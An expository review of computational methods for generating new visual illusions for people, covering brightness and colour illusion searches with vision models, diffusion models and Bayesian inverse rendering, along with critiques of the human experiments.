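# Using computer models to generate new visual illusions for people

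## What does it mean to search for an illusion by computer?

A visual illusion is an image or scene that looks different to people from what measurement shows. For example, when two squares of the same grey are placed on different backgrounds, one white and one black, the square on white looks darker. A photometer (an instrument that measures light) gives the same reading for both. Ibn al-Haytham, an 11th-century physicist, wrote about contrast effects of this kind.

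For most of the history of illusions, people made them by hand. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also searched for them by computer. An algorithm adjusts an image until a computer model of vision gets it wrong in a chosen way, and then researchers show the image to people to see whether they get it wrong too. A separate method uses image generators to make pictures that show one subject when upright and a different one when turned upside down.

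### What counts as an illusion

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2022), in *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models*, define an illusion much as above, as a conflict between what the viewer sees and what rulers, protractors and light meters measure. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, also require that the viewer can discover the error through other senses and that the illusion persists even when the viewer knows about it. The grey squares, for example, match when their backgrounds are covered but look different again once the backgrounds are uncovered, even to a viewer who knows they are the same. Misreading a street sign is different because a second look corrects the error.

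Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word "illusion" has no coherent definition, and that many so-called illusions are just consequences of how perception works or of artificial, impoverished pictures. One strand of the argument, given in *The Nature of Illusions*, is that when somebody arranges a scene to look like a different kind of scene, the eye receives nothing that would reveal the real one, so it makes no sense to call the result an error. That may well be right, but a computer search doesn't need to settle whether the visual system has made an error. It needs only a measurable fact and a viewer's answer to compare with it, so "illusion" here means a percept that departs from the measurable facts of the image or scene.

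People have also long used the word "illusion" more loosely, for ambiguous figures such as those of Necker, Boring and Rubin. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* describes these figures as open to different, mutually exclusive interpretations. People who look at them are not mistaken about anything, which will matter when counting successes.

### A recipe borrowed from attacks on neural networks

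An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known one starts from a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. After someone adds a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see, called a perturbation, the network labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described such inputs as "like optical illusions for machines". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) draws the same parallel, but notes that people craft human illusions by hand, whereas an algorithm generates the ones for machines. An algorithm might generate illusions for people as well.

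The algorithm needs a gradient, which nobody can compute for a human viewer. An image classifier usually outputs probabilities, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, and changing one pixel very slightly shifts the cat probability very slightly. The gradient lists these shifts for every pixel, which shows how to change each one to make "cat" more likely. Computing it for a person would require knowing the wiring of their brain and the strength of every connection. Asking the viewer doesn't help much either, because a person who says "the left one is lighter" will say so again after a one-pixel change.

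Attackers of machine-learning systems met the same obstacle whenever a system gave only a label and no probabilities. OpenAI explains that they got around it by training a substitute model that has a usable gradient, making adversarial examples for the substitute, and trying them on the original system, where they very often work. An image is said to transfer when it was found by searching one model but also works on another model, or on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different architectures or different training images, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, which is a quite different kind of program. Images optimized against five models at once are more likely to work on a sixth.

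A search for human illusions applies this trick to people. The algorithm searches a computer model of vision (the stand-in model) in place of the viewer, and the researchers hope that the illusions it finds will transfer to the brain. This can easily fail. The model's edge cases have to match those of people, as *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out. Agreement on ordinary photographs isn't enough, because an optimizer moves toward the odd images on which the model goes wrong, and a model that matches people almost everywhere else can still make errors there that people don't make. The panda is an example, since people still see a panda.

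(One point of definition causes trouble. Some descriptions build into the term that an adversarial example must look normal to people. Elsayed and colleagues object that this would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, and they define the term by the *mistake* alone.)

### The parts of a search

Every such search has five parts: a stand-in model of human vision, an objective, something the search may vary, something it must keep fixed, and a test on people. In the grey-squares example, Gomez-Villa and colleagues wanted new backgrounds that would make two equal squares look unequal. In one version, their stand-in model is ODOG, an established model of how people perceive brightness, which turns an image into a map of predicted responses. The objective, meaning the number the search is set to raise or lower, is the average predicted difference between the right square and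 the left one. The search may vary the background but not the squares, because the software pastes the same two grey patches onto each candidate background before the model processes it. Without this constraint, the search would paint one square lighter, and the model would correctly predict a real difference. Finally, people look at the images and say which square looks lighter or that they see no difference.

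Other searches fill the same slots differently.

| Search | Stand-in model | Objective | What may vary | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez-Villa and colleagues | A brightness model, or a neural network trained on an imaging task such as restoring damaged pictures | Predicted difference between two squares | The background | The squares stay identical |
| Chandra and colleagues (colour) | A model that infers object colours and lighting from an image | Distance between inferred and true colours | The light and the object colours | The image is a rendering of a simulated scene |
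| Sinapayen and Watanabe | A network trained to predict the next frame of a video | Strength and alignment of the motion predicted for a still image | The settings of a pattern generator | A still image made of concentric bands |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten image classifiers | Probability of a chosen wrong category | The pixels of a photograph | No pixel changes by more than a fixed amount |

The limit in the bottom row is called a pixel budget.

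Testing pictures on people is of little use if the researchers first pick out the ones that already look good to them. A search could produce a thousand failures and one striking illusion, and a paper could show only the illusion. A better measure is the yield, the share of a search's outputs that work on people before anyone picks out the good ones. Sinapayen and Watanabe label the sample pictures in their paper as hand-picked, but for most of the generated images in their survey, they used the first ones to pass a fixed score, regardless of how they looked.

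### Two ways of searching

Chandra and colleagues explain gradient search using the example of a thermometer. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. An old thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and today it reads 100. Someone who weighs the reading against the usual weather should believe the true temperature is about 95.9. The reverse problem is to find the reading that would make that person believe the temperature is exactly 100.

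The search tries to minimize the squared gap between the believed temperature and 100. At a reading of 100 the gap is about 4.1 degrees, and each extra degree on the thermometer raises the belief by about 0.86, so gradient descent raises the reading. With a step size of 0.1, the first step goes to about 100.7. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and after 100 of them the program of Chandra and colleagues reached 104.80 (the exact answer is 104.8). The search has found an input that produces a chosen belief, which is false if the true temperature is lower. Searching for an image works the same way, with many numbers to adjust instead of one.

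Evolutionary search requires a score for each candidate but no gradient. Sinapayen and Watanabe use five families of ten parameter sets, and each set draws a picture. Their program scores every picture, keeps the best in each family, mutates the parameters at random and repeats until a picture scores 0.8 out of 1. Pictures compete only within their family, so that the families can explore different sorts of pattern.

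An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so in principle people could supply the scores instead of a model. *Camouflaging an Object* (2014) mentions one such case, in which Reynolds evolved camouflage patterns with a human in the loop. But this requires someone to look at the candidates during the search. Gomez-Villa and colleagues point out that computing time is cheap compared with the time of human observers, so it is more practical to search with a model and involve people only at the end.

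### Three different outcomes

When a paper reports that an image "works" on people, the word can mean quite different things. It may mean that people misjudge a physical quantity, such as brightness, colour, size or speed. The grey squares are an example, and so is a still picture that seems to rotate, because its true speed is zero. An instrument or the pixel values can show whether the judgement is correct.

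It may instead mean a changed object category, as when people look at an altered photograph of a cat and answer "dog". The correct answer is harder to establish here, because no instrument can measure whether an image shows a cat. Elsayed and colleagues take the true category to be the one people gave to the unaltered photograph, and they assume that their changes are too small to alter it. They admit that it is philosophically difficult to say what an image "really" shows once it no longer depicts a real scene. The assumption gets weaker as the pixel budget grows, because with a large enough budget the search could draw a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer.

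The remaining outcome is a second valid reading. A visual anagram shows one subject upright and another after its pixels are rearranged, for instance by a half turn. A hybrid image shows one thing from afar and another from close up. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, can now make such images. They surprise people, but a viewer who names either subject is correct, and no measurement contradicts the answer. Only the other outcomes, false judgements and changed categories, mislead viewers. A high success rate for anagrams therefore does not show how easily a machine can find images that deceive.

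### From handmade illusions to searched ones

Physiologists such as Müller-Lyer and Ponzo first described many illusions scientifically in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. New illusions still appear slowly, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues call illusions "a really scarce resource". Psychologists and artists make them one at a time, and they find motion illusions mostly by trial and error.

Computer graphics researchers automated some of this work well before anyone searched a model of vision. Chi, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Animating Images*, built a program around the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, in which a repeating sequence of black, dark grey, white and light grey seems to drift. The program lays such sequences along flowing lines, shifts them so that light pieces sit beside dark ones, makes neighbouring regions flow in opposite directions, and picks suitable colours. Its output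 includes a version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* that appears to swirl. Chi and colleagues showed examples but reported no formal test on viewers, and they noted that the field still lacked a way to measure perceived motion. Mitra, Chu and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging Images*, automated a different effect, in which people can assemble a meaningful object out of seemingly meaningless pieces.

*Camouflage Images* (2010), by Chu, Hsu and colleagues, relies on a theory that vision first runs a fast search for single features, such as colour or texture, and then a slow one that combines them. Their program replaces a hidden animal's texture with that of the surrounding landscape so that the fast search fails, but keeps enough of the animal's light and dark areas for the slow search to succeed. In a study, 68 participants found the hidden figure in 75% of cases at the hardest setting, 88% at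 the middle one and 95% at the easiest. The rate could not have fallen as the settings got easier, because participants started with the hardest version and anyone who solved it automatically got credit for the easier ones. The average times, 27.5 seconds at the hardest setting and 8.3 at the easiest, come from the same procedure.

These programs also optimize, but they optimize a rule that somebody already knew. They can produce any number of Fraser-Wilcox pictures but can't find an effect that isn't in the rule.

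Williams and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to generate illusions by learning from examples. For *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, they collected 6,725 images from two illusion websites, along with a smaller set of 500 hand-picked ones. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from the training images, on a hand-picked subset. (The name is unrelated to adversarial examples.) After seven hours of training, it had produced "nothing of value". Williams and Yampolskiy (2019) report in the longer journal version, *Optical Illusion Images Dataset*, that the outputs had collapsed into a single type of picture.

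The experiment was a single trial run on default settings. It also had only a small, varied set of illusions to learn from, whereas a well-known face generator had learned from 30,000 pictures of faces. More data might have prevented the collapse, but Williams and Yampolskiy note that a picture can look just like an illusion without being one, and more data would not obviously solve that problem. In a pattern called Skye's Oblique Grating, the illusion depends on every other mark being turned by 90 degrees. Without those turns the illusion vanishes, though the picture looks much the same. A generator that learns to match the look of its examples gets no signal about that difference, whereas a human artist can see the effect of each attempt and change it. Williams and Yampolskiy concluded that a generator would need either feedback from people or an accurate proxy for human vision that it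 could try to deceive.

From 2018 on, several groups found that neural networks trained on natural images respond to some classic illusions of motion and brightness roughly as people do. These networks were therefore candidates for the proxy, and it became reasonable to use them to search for new illusions. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the preprint of the work by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, again used the kind of generator that had failed on the collected illusions. But now a model of vision scored each picture by how strong an illusion it predicted.

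## Can models of early vision produce new brightness and colour illusions?

Early vision is the stage at which the eye and brain register brightness, colour and edges, before they recognize objects. Models of this stage leave out what a picture depicts, so they are simple substitutes for a human viewer, and they can predict which of two grey squares will look lighter. Searching these models produces images that mislead people, but it is more doubtful that it produces new *kinds* of illusion.

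### One round of the search

Gomez-Villa and colleagues start from a generator, a network that has learned to turn a list of random numbers into a picture of some type, such as a texture, an airfield or a face. One round of their search has five steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a background.
2. The software pastes two identical targets onto it, such as two squares of the same grey.
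3. A vision model processes the whole picture and returns a response for each pixel.
4. A formula subtracts the response to one target from the response to the other.
5. An optimizer adjusts the generator, or the random numbers, so that the next background gives a larger difference.

The formula in step 4 is

f = (1/M) × (sum of u over the right target − sum of u over the left target)

where u is the vision model's response at a pixel and M is the number of pixels in each target. In other words, f is the average response to the right square minus the average response to the left one. A positive f means the model predicts that the right square looks lighter. For colour illusions, the same subtraction runs on one colour channel, for instance red if the right target should look redder. For yellow, the formula adds the red and green differences.

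Step 5 comes in two versions. If the generator stays fixed, the optimizer changes only the random numbers, and each run yields a single illusion. Alternatively, the optimizer retrains the generator itself, and afterwards every fresh list of random numbers gives another candidate. The risk of retraining is that the generator may stop making varied textures and produce only whatever scores highest. The training therefore minimizes a combined loss:

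L(final) = α × L + (1 − α) × L(illusion)

The background term is high when the picture doesn't look like the training images. The illusion term comes from f, and has to enter with a minus sign if lowering the loss is to strengthen the illusion. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts. (The 2019 preprint uses α for the weight on the illusion instead.)

### ODOG and RestoreNet

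Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested images from two quite different vision models on people. One was ODOG (oriented difference of Gaussians), a classical model that Blakeslee and McCourt published in 1999. It applies filters that compare small areas of the image with their surroundings, at several sizes and orientations, then rescales and combines the results. Its parameters are tuned to match human judgements of brightness.

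The other model, RestoreNet, is a small neural network that repairs photographs. Its makers slightly blurred ordinary photographs, added random noise, and trained the network to output the originals with the smallest possible squared error. The training did not involve illusions.

Photo-repair networks can stand in for people because they also shift the brightness of identical targets, often in the direction that people report. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three small networks, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct for coloured lighting, and then fed them five classic illusions. In greyscale, the noise-removal network shifted the targets in the human direction for four of the five. The other two networks shifted the targets in the Dungeon illusion in the opposite direction. In a follow-up,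 *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), they found that RestoreNet reproduced all five illusions in greyscale.

A model's agreement with people on five classic drawings is weak evidence that it can stand in for them, and the 2018 tests had already found a mismatch. People usually see a stronger effect when the pattern is finer, but the noise-removal network's effect got weaker when the researchers made the pattern finer than their standard size. An optimizer could run into mismatches like this one, and nobody would notice until people looked at the results.

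### Why the search slides back to the textbook illusion

In a toy model, the response to a target is its brightness minus half the brightness of its surround, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If two targets both have a brightness of 0.5, the response is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the one with a surround of 0.2, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the one with a surround of 0.8. The model therefore predicts that the target on the darker surround looks lighter, by 0.3.

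The search can increase this difference by darkening the dark surround and lightening the light one until they are black and white. With surrounds of 0 and 1, the responses are 0.5 and 0, and the difference of 0.5 is the largest this model can give. The result is the textbook contrast illusion, with one grey square on a black background and another on a white background.

A background term counters this by favouring surrounds closer to mid-grey. In the toy example, it could be the sum of the surrounds' squared distances from mid-grey. The loss is then α times this penalty, minus (1 − α) times the predicted difference. With α at 0.5, the best surrounds are 0.25 and 0.75, and the predicted difference is 0.25. With α at 0.8, the best surrounds are about 0.44 and 0.56, and the predicted difference shrinks to about 0.06, which is hardly an illusion. If α is one third or less, the best surrounds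 are black and white again.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues saw the same trade-off with real images. With α at 0, the pictures no longer resembled the training textures, and without careful tuning they drifted toward the textbook illusion. Raising α made the backgrounds look better but eventually removed the illusion. They settled on 0.001, which isn't comparable to the toy's value because the two terms have different scales. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* describes the most extreme case, with no background term and a generator that had never learned to make textures. Within a few iterations, every image in a batch was the same version of the textbook illusion.

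Even with faces as backgrounds and an image classifier as the vision model, the search still tended to put a dark region around one target and a lighter region around the other, using features such as hair.

The textbook illusion is very strong for people, so the search meets its objective by finding it, but this doesn't help anyone who wants new illusions. The variety has to come from the background term, which doesn't measure vision.

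### What ten people saw

Ten people, none of them an author, looked at 100 images, 50 made with each vision model. For each image, they chose the lighter square or said they saw no difference, with no time limit. The researchers randomized which side should look lighter, so a habit of answering "left" would not have helped.

| Vision model | Predicted direction | No difference | Opposite direction |
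|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| RestoreNet | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Both together | 70% | 23% | 8% |

When people saw a difference, it went the predicted way nine times out of ten. If the backgrounds had had no effect and people had guessed, the predicted and opposite answers would have been about equally common. So the illusions do transfer from the models to people. But the models had classed all of these pictures as illusions, and people did not see the illusion in three out of ten responses.

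The 70% is close to a yield, because *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* explains that the researchers drew the test images at random from those that the vision model classed as illusions at various stages of training. Human judgement still played a part, since they had first tuned the weights by hand to get a good mixture of variety and strength. The figure is also a percentage of responses, not of images, so it could mean that most images fooled about seven people in ten, or that 70 images fooled everybody and 30 fooled nobody.

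ODOG's small lead over RestoreNet means little because the researchers couldn't be sure they had found the best weights for either model. They warn in the preprint against ranking the two on this result, which matters to anyone hoping to use such images to choose between vision models.

### New images, known illusions

Gomez-Villa and colleagues concede that, with standard measures of difference in step 4, their method can be seen as just a way to produce variants of existing illusions. The objective, to make two equal squares differ in predicted brightness, already describes a known illusion, so the search only fills in the background. They still see a use for the variants, because nobody knows which textured surroundings produce the strongest effect, and a search could look for them.

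To find other kinds of illusion, the search would need a different measure. In the preprint, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tried this with striped targets, searching for a background that made one patch of stripes look higher in contrast than an identical patch. They judged that the illusion worked for horizontal and vertical stripes. For stripes at 45 degrees, the optimizer again found a background that satisfied the objective, but the effect was too weak for a person to see. They did not formally test either case. Texture models and contour models could be used in the same way, though the researchers leave those for later work. They rule out illusions that depend on interpreting a scene, which would include the 2015 photograph of a dress whose colours people disagreed about.

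### Illusions from the statistics of photographs

Hirsch and Tal (2020) criticize this framework in *Color Visual Illusions* because its results depend on the vision model it uses and the balance between its two loss terms. Their alternative uses a theory that how bright something looks depends on how often that brightness has occurred in similar surroundings, over evolution and over a person's lifetime. It does not include a model of the eye or brain.

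They trained a network on 16-by-16-pixel patches from a large collection of scene photographs to estimate how likely any patch is. To analyse the grey squares, they held a surround fixed, filled the centre with each of 256 brightness levels in turn, and recorded the likelihood of each patch. They then computed the percentile rank of the actual grey, the share of the likelihood at or below it. If only 20% of centres in bright surroundings are mid-grey or darker, for example, mid-grey has a rank of 20 there. In dark surroundings its rank might be 80. The theory predicts that the higher-ranked grey looks lighter, and people do see the square on the dark background as lighter.

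The same calculation accounts for White's illusion, which the toy model above gets wrong. In this illusion, grey blocks interrupt black and white horizontal bars. A block in a white bar has mostly dark edges because black bars lie above and below it. Subtracting the surround would make the block look lighter, but people see it as darker. The network estimates that the gap in a white bar most likely holds something light, so grey ranks low there and should look dark.

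Hirsch and Tal generate illusions by running the network in reverse. The network encodes each image patch as a list of numbers, which are closer to zero for more typical patches. Their program takes a photograph with a marked target area and encodes every overlapping patch outside the target. It then moves the numbers slightly toward or away from zero, decodes them back into patches and averages the overlaps. This produces two versions of the photograph, one with slightly more typical surroundings and the other with less typical ones. The target pixels are the same in both, but they should look different.

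The published examples again show effects that psychologists already knew, including a contrast effect, a White-like effect on striped fabric, and a natural grid with stronger or weaker illusory grey blobs at its crossings. Hirsch and Tal ask readers to look at them on a screen, but they report no test on viewers and leave measuring the generated illusions as a future problem, so there is no success rate to compare with the 70%. Their method also gives less control. The program changes whatever makes a patch more or less typical, whether colour, brightness or something else, whereas Gomez-Villa and colleagues can ask for a redder right-hand target.

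### Colour illusions inside realistic pictures

The backgrounds in the ten-person test were small textures. Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, moved the search to a diffusion model, which can draw almost any scene from a text prompt. They first ran such a model backwards, taking a finished picture of the two identical grey squares toward noise. After a few steps, the square on white had become darker than the other, as it looks to people.

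They checked this on 22,366 greyscale illusions in which certain regions look darker than they are. At the strictest setting, which requires a clear darkening, ten backward steps gave the right answer for 84% of images, compared with 37% for ODOG. The test compares each region only with its own original brightness, so a model that darkened the entire picture would also pass. On three smaller sets of colour illusions, the model's predictions matched between 90% and 100% of the expected answers to questions about the marked regions.

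The program searches for an illusion while it generates the picture. The user chooses a prompt (one was "photo of many happy dogs together"), two target regions and the colour that both targets will have. At each denoising step, the program adds the targets to the half-finished picture, measures the average red, green and blue in each region, and adjusts the picture so that these averages approach two different chosen values. A second term keeps the targets from looking out of place. At the end, the program pastes flat targets of the original colour into the enlarged picture, so that their pixels are identical.

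Fifteen people with normal colour vision then looked at 40 of these images, mixed in random order with 40 control images made without the illusion term. For each image, they said whether the two targets were identical or different. On average they answered "different" for 64% of the illusion images and 13% of the controls.

The controls improve on the earlier test by showing how often people report a difference that the search didn't create. But the question is looser, since a viewer who saw the left target as greener when the search had aimed for redder would still count as a success. In the earlier experiment, 70% of answers were in the predicted direction, and about 77% reported some difference. That experiment used different images and allowed three answers, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the 64% here. The researchers also don't report how they chose the 40 images, so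 64% may not be the success rate for all the images the search generates.

Two classical models, ODOG and CIWAM, detected illusions far more often in images made with the illusion term. According to the supplement to *The Art of Deception*, ODOG detected an illusion at the strictest setting in 0.3% of images made without the term and 61% of images made with it at full weight. For CIWAM, the figures were 0.5% and 40%. The search used neither model, so the illusions transferred between models as well as to people.

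Someone who only wants many realistic versions of a known colour illusion can make them without searching a vision model. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, used a program to draw simple versions of known contrast and stripe illusions, then had a diffusion model turn them into scenes with the same layout of colours. In one, two equally coloured squares became the walls on either side of a baseball player. They made a third type by putting colour filters over photographs. Their collection has 19,000 images, half of them controls. They recruited 241 people, showed each image to five of them, and kept an image as an illusion only if at least three were deceived. This selection is useful for a test set, but it means the set doesn't show how often the method produces a working illusion.

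### Why would a network that cleans images shift brightness?

RestoreNet and diffusion models both learn to remove noise from pictures, and both change the brightness of identical patches roughly as people do. This is likely because they use neighbouring pixels to repair each pixel. Estimating a noisy pixel's true value from its neighbours pulls a patch's brightness toward that of its surroundings, while undoing blur exaggerates the difference between them. A network that has learned these adjustments keeps making them when it receives a clean drawing.

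Some of the 2018 results fit this. In the Dungeon illusion, people see the targets shift toward their surroundings. The noise-removal network reproduced this shift in greyscale, while the deblurring network did the reverse. Only the deblurring network reproduced the greyscale Chevreul illusion, in which even bands of grey seem to have lighter and darker edges. But the deblurring network also reproduced the colour version of the Dungeon illusion, so the account is at best partial. Noise isn't essential either, since *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites work in which networks that learned to rebuild pictures from their edges reproduced illusions in which a surface seems to fill in with colour or brightness.

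A perfect noise-removal network would leave a noise-free picture unchanged. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* tested a much deeper, 17-layer network that came close to this. It barely changed the pictures, and it failed to reproduce three of the five greyscale illusions. The small networks may therefore respond to illusions as people do partly because they remove noise imperfectly.

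Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, examined the internal layers of networks rather than their output. They used 35 colour illusions, each with two physically identical regions, and measured how differently each layer responded to the two. They report this as an effect size, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. At the most sensitive layers, effect sizes ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 for models trained to remove noise and from 0.21 to 0.49 for networks trained to classify images. For two networks with the same basic design, the effect size was 0.71 for the one trained to remove noise and 0.29 for the classifier. This suggests that the task matters more than the design, which makes sense because a noise remover has to estimate how bright each region is, while a classifier can mostly ignore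 brightness.

Those scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Ranka and Chopra also tested five untrained copies of the network that scored 0.71, each with random connections. The copies' scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.74, so one untrained copy scored higher than the trained network. Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of training from that of the network's design, and that 35 images is a small sample.

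Their other main result is that a network's internal responses to an illusion seem not to affect its output. When they copied these responses into a network that was processing a version of the picture without the illusion, the output pixels did not measurably change in any of the four models they tried. This could explain why the 17-layer network returned the pictures almost unchanged even though it may have responded to the illusions internally, but nobody has checked.

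It also conflicts with the explanation in *The Art of Deception*, which treats the brightness shifts during backward diffusion as a sign that the model processes unusual images much as people do. Ranka and Chopra suspect that the shifts arise because added noise destroys the fine detail of the surroundings faster than it destroys the target. If they are right, the search used a side effect of the noise to predict what people would see. The resulting pictures still made people see two identical patches as different 64% of the time.

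## Can a Bayesian model of perception be searched for images that people misread?

Models of early vision can't account for illusions that depend on interpreting a scene, such as the 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that many people see as white and gold. People apparently see different colours because they make different assumptions about the lighting. Chandra and colleagues searched for illusions of this kind using a model that infers the objects and lighting in a picture, as a stand-in for a human viewer. They found pictures whose colours people disagree about. The evidence for their other two kinds of illusion is mostly their own impressions.

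### Inferring a scene from an image

Many different scenes can produce the same image. A grey patch in a photograph could be a white object in dim light or a dark object in bright light, and the patch alone doesn't settle which. According to the Bayesian account of vision, people settle it by favouring the sorts of scene that are common. In symbols,

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

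The last term is the prior, the probability of the scene before anyone looks at the image. The term before it measures how well the scene explains the image. A program can calculate this by rendering the scene, as a video game does, and comparing the result with the image, allowing for a little noise in each pixel. Multiplying the two terms, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the scenes add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each scene given the image.

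Rendering produces an image from a scene, and inverse rendering infers a scene from an image. Chandra and colleagues call their search "inverse inverse rendering" because they look for an image that makes the model infer a chosen or mistaken scene.

The thermometer example from the introduction shows both directions. The usual weather has a variance of 25 (the standard deviation of 5, squared), and the thermometer's error has a variance of 4. Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by one over its variance, so for a reading of m,

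estimate = (70/25 + m/4) / (1/25 + 1/4) = (4 × 70 + 25 × m) / 29

A reading of 100 degrees gives an estimate of 2780/29, or 95.86 degrees. For the estimate to be 100 degrees, 25 × m must equal 2900 − 280 = 2620, so the reading m must be 104.8 degrees.

The formula also shows when a sensible observer goes wrong. Suppose the thermometer reads the true temperature, T. The estimate is then off by 4 × (T − 70)/29 degrees, which is zero on a 70-degree day and 4.1 degrees on a 100-degree day. So an observer who weighs the evidence correctly still makes errors, with the largest ones in unusual conditions. A search for large errors will therefore tend toward unusual scenes that look like common ones.

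### Getting a gradient from random samples

There is no such formula for a picture of a lit object, because rendering is too complicated. Instead, the program draws random scenes from the posterior and averages them. It draws them using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the possible scenes as a landscape with the most probable ones at the bottom of valleys. The program gives an imaginary ball a random push, simulates its motion for a fixed time, and records where it ends up as one sample. Another push gives the next. The ball spends more time in the valleys, so probable scenes come up more often. In the thermometer example, 1,000 samples of 300 simulated steps each gave an average of 95.959, close to the exact 95.86.

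The gradient describes how the estimate would change if the simulation were repeated with the same random pushes but a slightly higher thermometer reading. The valley would move a little, so the ball would end up in a slightly different place. Because every step of the motion is smooth arithmetic, software can calculate how far each sample moves per degree of change in the reading. Averaging these rates gives the gradient of the estimate. For a picture, the same calculation shows how the inferred colours or positions would change if the search altered the scene.

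The method normally ends each simulated roll by accepting or rejecting the new position, to correct for numerical errors in the simulation. Chandra and colleagues left out this step because a yes-or-no decision can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. Leaving it out biases the samples slightly.

The other complication is memory. Calculating a gradient usually means storing every intermediate result. With the thermometer's settings, those results would come from about 300,000 simulated steps, and for a vision model each step involves rendering. Their program instead runs the simulated motion backwards from its end and recalculates the intermediate results as it needs them. This lets it produce each of their illusions in minutes on a graphics card.

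### Erasers that people see in different colours

The colour search uses simulated pictures of wedge-shaped pencil erasers in two colours. Chandra and colleagues chose erasers because people recognize them easily and because their matt surfaces have no shiny highlights to reveal the colour of the light. Erasers also come in many colours, so the model can treat every colour as equally likely.

The model includes a prior for the colour temperature of the light, a scale that runs from orange to bluish. The prior has a mean of 6,500 kelvin, about the same as daylight, and a standard deviation of 1,000. This is rather narrow, since the warm-white bulbs that many people use in the evening, at about 2,700 kelvin, are almost four standard deviations below the mean.

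The search adjusts the light and the erasers' true colours to make the model's inferred colours as wrong as possible. An extra term favours differences between the two erasers, which makes the pictures more interesting.

Chandra and colleagues ran the search from 30 random starting points. Most runs produced one of three classes of illusion, and the researchers hand-picked two representative pictures from each class. They then showed all six pictures to 60 people recruited online, in random order and mixed with control pictures for which the model's errors were much smaller. For each picture, participants set the two eraser colours with colour pickers, while a second display showed their choices under neutral light, and rated their confidence. The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, such as a question about what the sliders measured, which left 35 people.

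The reported colours varied widely in hue for the six illusions, but for the controls they clustered tightly and differed only slightly in saturation. Chandra and colleagues show every answer as a coloured swatch but don't report a measure of the spread. Losing 25 of 60 participants is a lot, and people's screens at home differ. But the remaining 35 people each judged both sets of pictures on the same screen, so neither problem easily explains why their answers varied widely only for the illusions.

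A simulated eraser has one true colour, so when people report clearly different hues, at least some of them have misjudged it. But the researchers don't report how many participants chose the true colour and how many chose the wrong colour that the model inferred. The experiment therefore shows that people disagree about the colours in the pictures, but not that they make the *same* mistake as the model. And because the researchers picked the six pictures by hand, we can't estimate from the experiment what share of the 30 runs produced pictures that people misread.

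### Why a search for errors found disagreement

The search looked for pictures that the model gets wrong, and its objective did not reward disagreement among viewers. Chandra and colleagues attribute the disagreement to people having different priors, whereas the model has one fixed prior. Viewers whose expectations match the model's should make the same mistake, while others should see the colours correctly.

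In the thermometer example, suppose a second person also expects 70 degrees on average but thinks the weather varies more, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5. When the thermometer reads 70, both people estimate 70 degrees. When it reads 100, the first person estimates 95.9 degrees and the second estimates 98.8. Their estimates differ more the further the reading is from 70. Participants likewise agreed on the controls and disagreed on the pictures that the search had pushed toward large errors.

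This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers report no measurement of what light each participant expected. The illusions may instead contain too little information. Under pure green light, for example, a viewer can't tell how much red light a surface would reflect and might have to guess. But pure guessing is unlikely, because some participants reported widely different colours with high confidence.

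Pictures that people designed by hand give better evidence that expectations matter. For *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) photographed pink rubber clogs worn with white socks in greenish light, which they adjusted until the clogs reflected roughly grey light. The socks took on the colour of the light. A viewer who assumes that the socks are white can discount the green and see pink clogs, while a viewer who thinks that the socks are green has no reason to make that correction.

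Wallisch and Karlovich analysed answers from 5,762 people. About 98% agreed on the clogs' colour in normal light. In the most divisive picture, the most common answer was green, at 40%, and four different answers each got more than 10%. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the clogs as pink as people who didn't. The explanation based on different priors predicts this, but the priors seem to be quite specific. How people saw this picture strongly predicted how they saw a similar photograph of a sneaker, but predicted little or nothing about how they saw the dress. Wallisch and Karlovich suspect that how people see the clogs depends on their expectations about fabric, and how they see the dress depends on their expectations about light. If so, a single prior about light, even one fitted to each viewer, would not predict every such illusion.

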